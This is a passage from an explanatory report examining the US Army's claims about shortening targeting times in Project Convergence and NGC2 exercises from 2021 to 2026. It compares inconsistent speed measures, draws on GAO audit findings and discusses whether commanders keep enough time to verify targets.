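The Army followed part of this advice. Col. Toby Magsig, who designed and ran PC21, said in the CSIS discussion that Spoehr had cautioned the organisers. They did not want to repeat the Network Integration Evaluation, an earlier series of Army trials that Magsig said had outgrown its usefulness. Lambert, the lead analyst, compared those trials to a "petting zoo" where companies showed off their products. For PC21, a board of 19 three-star officers from five services spent about six months agreeing on five questions, including how the technologies would perform when communications were poor or intermittent.

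The event still grew as Spoehr had feared. It involved more than 110 technologies, up from about 30, and seven scenarios instead of one. Soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division took part, and the work in the desert lasted seven weeks.

The Army collected far more data than it had published about Yuma. Lambert had more than 300 analysts and data collectors, who recorded what soldiers did and gathered log files from the equipment. They came from the Army Test and Evaluation Command and three agencies within Army Futures Command, which was running the event. Lambert's own research centre reported directly to Richardson, the command's acting head. Lambert said this protected the analysts from offices with a stake in particular equipment, but it did not make them independent of the command whose success they were measuring.

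PC21 also included the network attacks missing from the 2020 event. Each scenario ran for about a week, and on Fridays the teams worked with a disrupted network. Defense One's *What Worked, What Didn't at Army's Second Connect-Everything Experiment* (2021) also reports that one day in five was set aside for this. Magsig said the organisers had blocked satellite navigation, satellite communications and line-of-sight radio. The equipment could respond by switching routes, for example from a high-orbit satellite to a low-orbit one or a ground link.

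Asked about these conditions, Richardson said, "It did have an effect," but did not say how large. He added that the teams "broke the network a couple of times" to find its limits. Their own equipment also strained it. Magsig said that on some days, automatic messages reporting each unit's position took up 96 per cent of the available bandwidth.

Col. Eric VanDenBosch, of the Army team responsible for network modernisation, told Defense One that making a radio signal more resistant to attack could reduce its range or capacity. Either could slow targeting, because a message may need more relays if the range is shorter, and a satellite image takes longer to send if there is less capacity.

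None of the speakers at CSIS gave a separate time for the disrupted days, so Richardson's statement that the Army had got the process "down to seconds" may apply only to the days when the network worked normally. Lambert's team had set up a database for comparing results from one year to the next, so the Army may well be able to make the comparison. Magsig said it had passed its findings to commanders at the secret and top secret levels.

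The analysts also found problems that a short sensor-to-shooter time would not reveal. Tracking data got worse when a satellite lost sight of the target. Robots sometimes misidentified targets, and soldiers rewrote the algorithms between runs. The services had no common message format for reporting that a target had been destroyed. Magsig warned that without one, an algorithm could keep sending ammunition at a wreck, and his team proposed a format. The 20-second timing at Yuma had ended before this last step of the kill chain.

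Defense One described the 2021 event as still "a carefully planned demonstration", although the disrupted days made it a harder test than Yuma.

Murray gave a targeting time in public in 2020, but officials later became less willing to do so. At the 2024 event, according to the American Legion (2024), Alex Miller and Ross Coffman would not give specific times because they did not want to reveal too much to adversaries. That concern is reasonable, but without the times, outsiders had no way to check Miller's claim that the Army "at times" saw a hundredfold improvement.

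### No common measure of progress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's wider effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. Project Convergence was the Army's contribution to that effort. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that, more than five years after the effort began, the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment or tracking progress towards its goals. Officials at several of the military's major commands could not explain how their own projects contributed.

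GAO also found that the organisations running experiments often recorded what they had learned but did not share it widely, so others risked spending time on problems that had already been solved. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations to share lessons and address the main obstacles. It only partly accepted the recommendation for a framework, arguing that a management process it was still introducing would serve that purpose. GAO agreed that the process could largely do so once it matured.

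GAO did not assess the 20-second claim, but its findings help explain why the claim's progress from one event to the next is hard to trace. Without agreed measures, each organisation can choose its own starting point, stopping point and baseline. Some of the successes GAO described were not timings, such as U.S. Central Command's statement that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. A headquarters can achieve that by working on more targets at once, even if each one takes as long as before.

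By March 2025 the Army itself was reconsidering the event. Its chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, told Breaking Defense that he thought that year's experiment was worthwhile but did not want to continue the series out of habit. Breaking Defense's *Army chief mulls Project Convergence's future, with industry mixed on event's value* quotes an unnamed industry source who said there was "maybe too much flash" and that five years of events had not moved any items into regular use. The same source wanted the Army to improve the event rather than abandon it, and two others described good experiences. All three were anonymous and had products to sell, but the criticism is close to what Spoehr had predicted.

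### Testing the new system in 2025 and early 2026

From September 2025 the Army concentrated on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its newer battlefield data and software system. The 4th Infantry Division tested one version in Colorado in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. The first exercise was closer to a controlled comparison than Yuma was, because soldiers fired a howitzer at one target using the new artillery software, AXS, and at another using the old software, AFATDS.

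The old and new systems differed most clearly before any firing. During a rehearsal, soldiers spent more than two hours fixing a fault in how the old system counted days. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) reports that the new system was ready before the crew had finished digging in the gun. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* says crews were "digitally ready in under 30 seconds". That figure could be confused with the Army's 20 seconds, but it measures how long the software took to get ready, not how long it took to engage a target.

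A two-hour fault matters more than a few minutes saved on each message, but it would be left out of the results if testers timed only the missions that worked. One shot with each system is too few to show how often such faults occur, and neither Breaking Defense nor the Army's account, *'It's about lethal formations'* (Heininger, 2025), gives a time from detection to firing for either shot. Officials told Breaking Defense that they were validating the system, not stressing it. Heininger wrote that later exercises would include jamming and degraded communications.

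The 20-minute figure reappeared in December 2025, at Ivy Sting 3. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a decision to strike could previously take up to 20 minutes while staff checked that the airspace, the troops on the ground and the weapon were ready. "We've gone from minutes to, right now, seconds," said Maj. Walt Ange, who led the cell responsible for this work. The figure covered only these checks, whereas in 2020 it had covered most of the kill chain. The newspaper did not say who had measured it.

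In that exercise, the guns fired, but AXS could not calculate some of the missions. One soldier called the result an "admin shoot", meaning that it met a formal requirement without being demanding training. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said the code involved had not been due until January. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives. Both reports can be accurate, because Ange's "seconds" refers to approval, which is a separate step from the calculations that failed. But a fast approval is of little use if the software can't then work out how to aim the gun.

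The 25th Infantry Division tested another version in Hawaii. *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific*, Bailey's 2026 article for the Army, reports that the division had "accelerated its digital kill chain in just three months" but gives no times. Lockheed Martin, which led the work on that version's software, made a stronger claim about a later exercise, though its wording was as loose as Coffman's in 2020. The company's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* says that AI and shared data could compress the kill chain "from minutes to seconds".

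Breaking Defense reported that in another exercise before July 2026, the opposing force did well by degrading the division's systems without jamming them completely. Soldiers have a clear reason to switch links when one fails completely, but they may keep waiting for one that has only slowed down. A process that takes seconds on a good network may then take minutes.

### The division test of July 2026

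The hardest test came in July 2026 at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin. The 4th Infantry Division sent more than 8,500 soldiers, according to DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave desert* (2026). They faced the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, the centre's resident opposing force. Terrill (2026), in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, put the total at about 10,000 participants. The 2020 event had about 500, and its targets did not fight back.

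Ellis told reporters that the division had expected to fight for nine days without a break. He said the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions worked well and helped soldiers to direct fire and move faster. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* reports that some soldiers had trouble with connections and overheating equipment. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" and planned to spend another year refining how the division used it.

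More than 100 assessors collected results. Computer simulations added imaginary units, whose messages increased the load on the network. Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, quotes Lt. Col. Charles Timm, who led the simulation work, as comparing this to a "rheostat", a control that can turn the traffic up as required. In July, the Army was still developing more complex simulations of disrupted networks, and Timm hoped to have a fuller model of effects such as jamming by the next experiment.

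The Army set out to measure speed. *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026) quotes an officer who said the event would help evaluate "how quickly data moves across the network". Afterwards, *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) reported that NGC2 had been shown to shorten the digital kill chain, with soldiers able to deal with more targets in less time. Neither article gives a figure, and neither do Borgeson, Terrill or Axios. The exercises and events after 2020 produced several statements about speed, but they refer to different measures.

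| Source | Event | What the time covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS discussion | PC21 | Seeing a target to rounds landing | "Seconds", from 14 minutes |
| American Legion | 2024 event | Sensor to someone who can act on the target | About a hundredfold faster "at times" |
| Defence Industry Europe | Ivy Sting 1, 2025 | Getting a gun crew's software ready | Under 30 seconds |
| The Washington Times | Ivy Sting 3, 2025 | Checks before a decision to strike | "Seconds", from up to 20 minutes |
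| U.S. Army | July 2026 | "Digital kill chain" | Shorter, no figure |

Fort Irwin was a good place to settle the question, because Richardson's 14-minute average came from the same training centre. If the assessors recorded when soldiers first saw each target and when the rounds landed, the Army could compare the new average with the old one under broadly similar conditions. It would be harder to separate the software's effect from the effect of practice. Ellis had said in December that he would not take the old command systems to the event, so there was probably no comparison group.

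GAO published another report, *Army Modernization* (2026), on 20 August, three weeks after the Army declared NGC2 ready to expand. It mainly criticised the Army for lacking a detailed schedule and a long-term cost estimate. It gave no targeting times, but it described the Army test command's evaluation of an Ivy Sting exercise held in January and February. The evaluators found the communications equipment resilient and effective, but noted that the exercise had not stressed it to full capacity. They said future tests would examine how the software worked with disrupted connections.

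Later users may also get less help than the test divisions did. DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans* (2026) reports that Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying the system, said new units might not have as much time to prepare. So a time achieved by a division that had practised for ten months with the system's makers close by would be a poor guide to how the next division will perform.

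### How much the last few minutes matter

The advantage of a reliable 20-second process over the three minutes that Defense One reported for some Russian crews would depend on how long the target stays in place. In its report on Ivy Sting 1, Breaking Defense wrote that forces have seven to eight minutes to move before they come under fire, a lesson the Army drew from Ukraine.

Suppose a gun stays in one place for eight minutes, a drone is equally likely to spot it at any point in that time, and a shell takes one minute to arrive. A crew that fires three minutes after the sighting has a 50 per cent chance of landing its shell before the gun moves. The chance rises to about 83 per cent if the crew fires after 20 seconds, and falls to zero if it takes 14 minutes, Richardson's average.

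On these assumptions, cutting targeting time to three minutes provides more of the benefit than cutting it further to 20 seconds, though the further cut is still worthwhile. The further cut matters more against a gun that moves after two or three minutes, and hardly at all against a bridge or a supply depot.

### Time to verify a target

Very fast targeting also raises a legal objection that applies to military AI generally. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If software shortens the time between detection and attack, the people responsible may have too little time to notice its mistakes.

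The Army responds that a person still makes the decision. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, whose office develops NGC2, told Bailey that AI would remain "a decision aid" and that commanders would make the final judgement. Magsig said much the same at CSIS in 2022, citing a Pentagon policy that requires a human decision before the use of lethal force.

This addresses the fear that a machine will choose to kill by itself, but does not show that the person has enough time or information to check the target. Magsig said commanders had relied on live video in the last war but would have to decide using "small amounts of data" in the next. In a February 2026 exercise with a simulated target, leaders verified and approved the mission "with a few clicks", according to the Department of War (2026). As at Yuma, the people approving the strike did not have to rule out civilians.

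Faster software doesn't have to reduce the time for such checks. If it saves ten minutes of retyping coordinates and passing messages between headquarters, a commander could spend two of them examining the target and still fire much sooner than before. Whether commanders would take that time depends partly on how many targets they have to handle. GAO's 2025 report says that a targeting team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day, and that officials thought AI could eventually raise this to 5,000, which works out to one about every 17 seconds around the clock.
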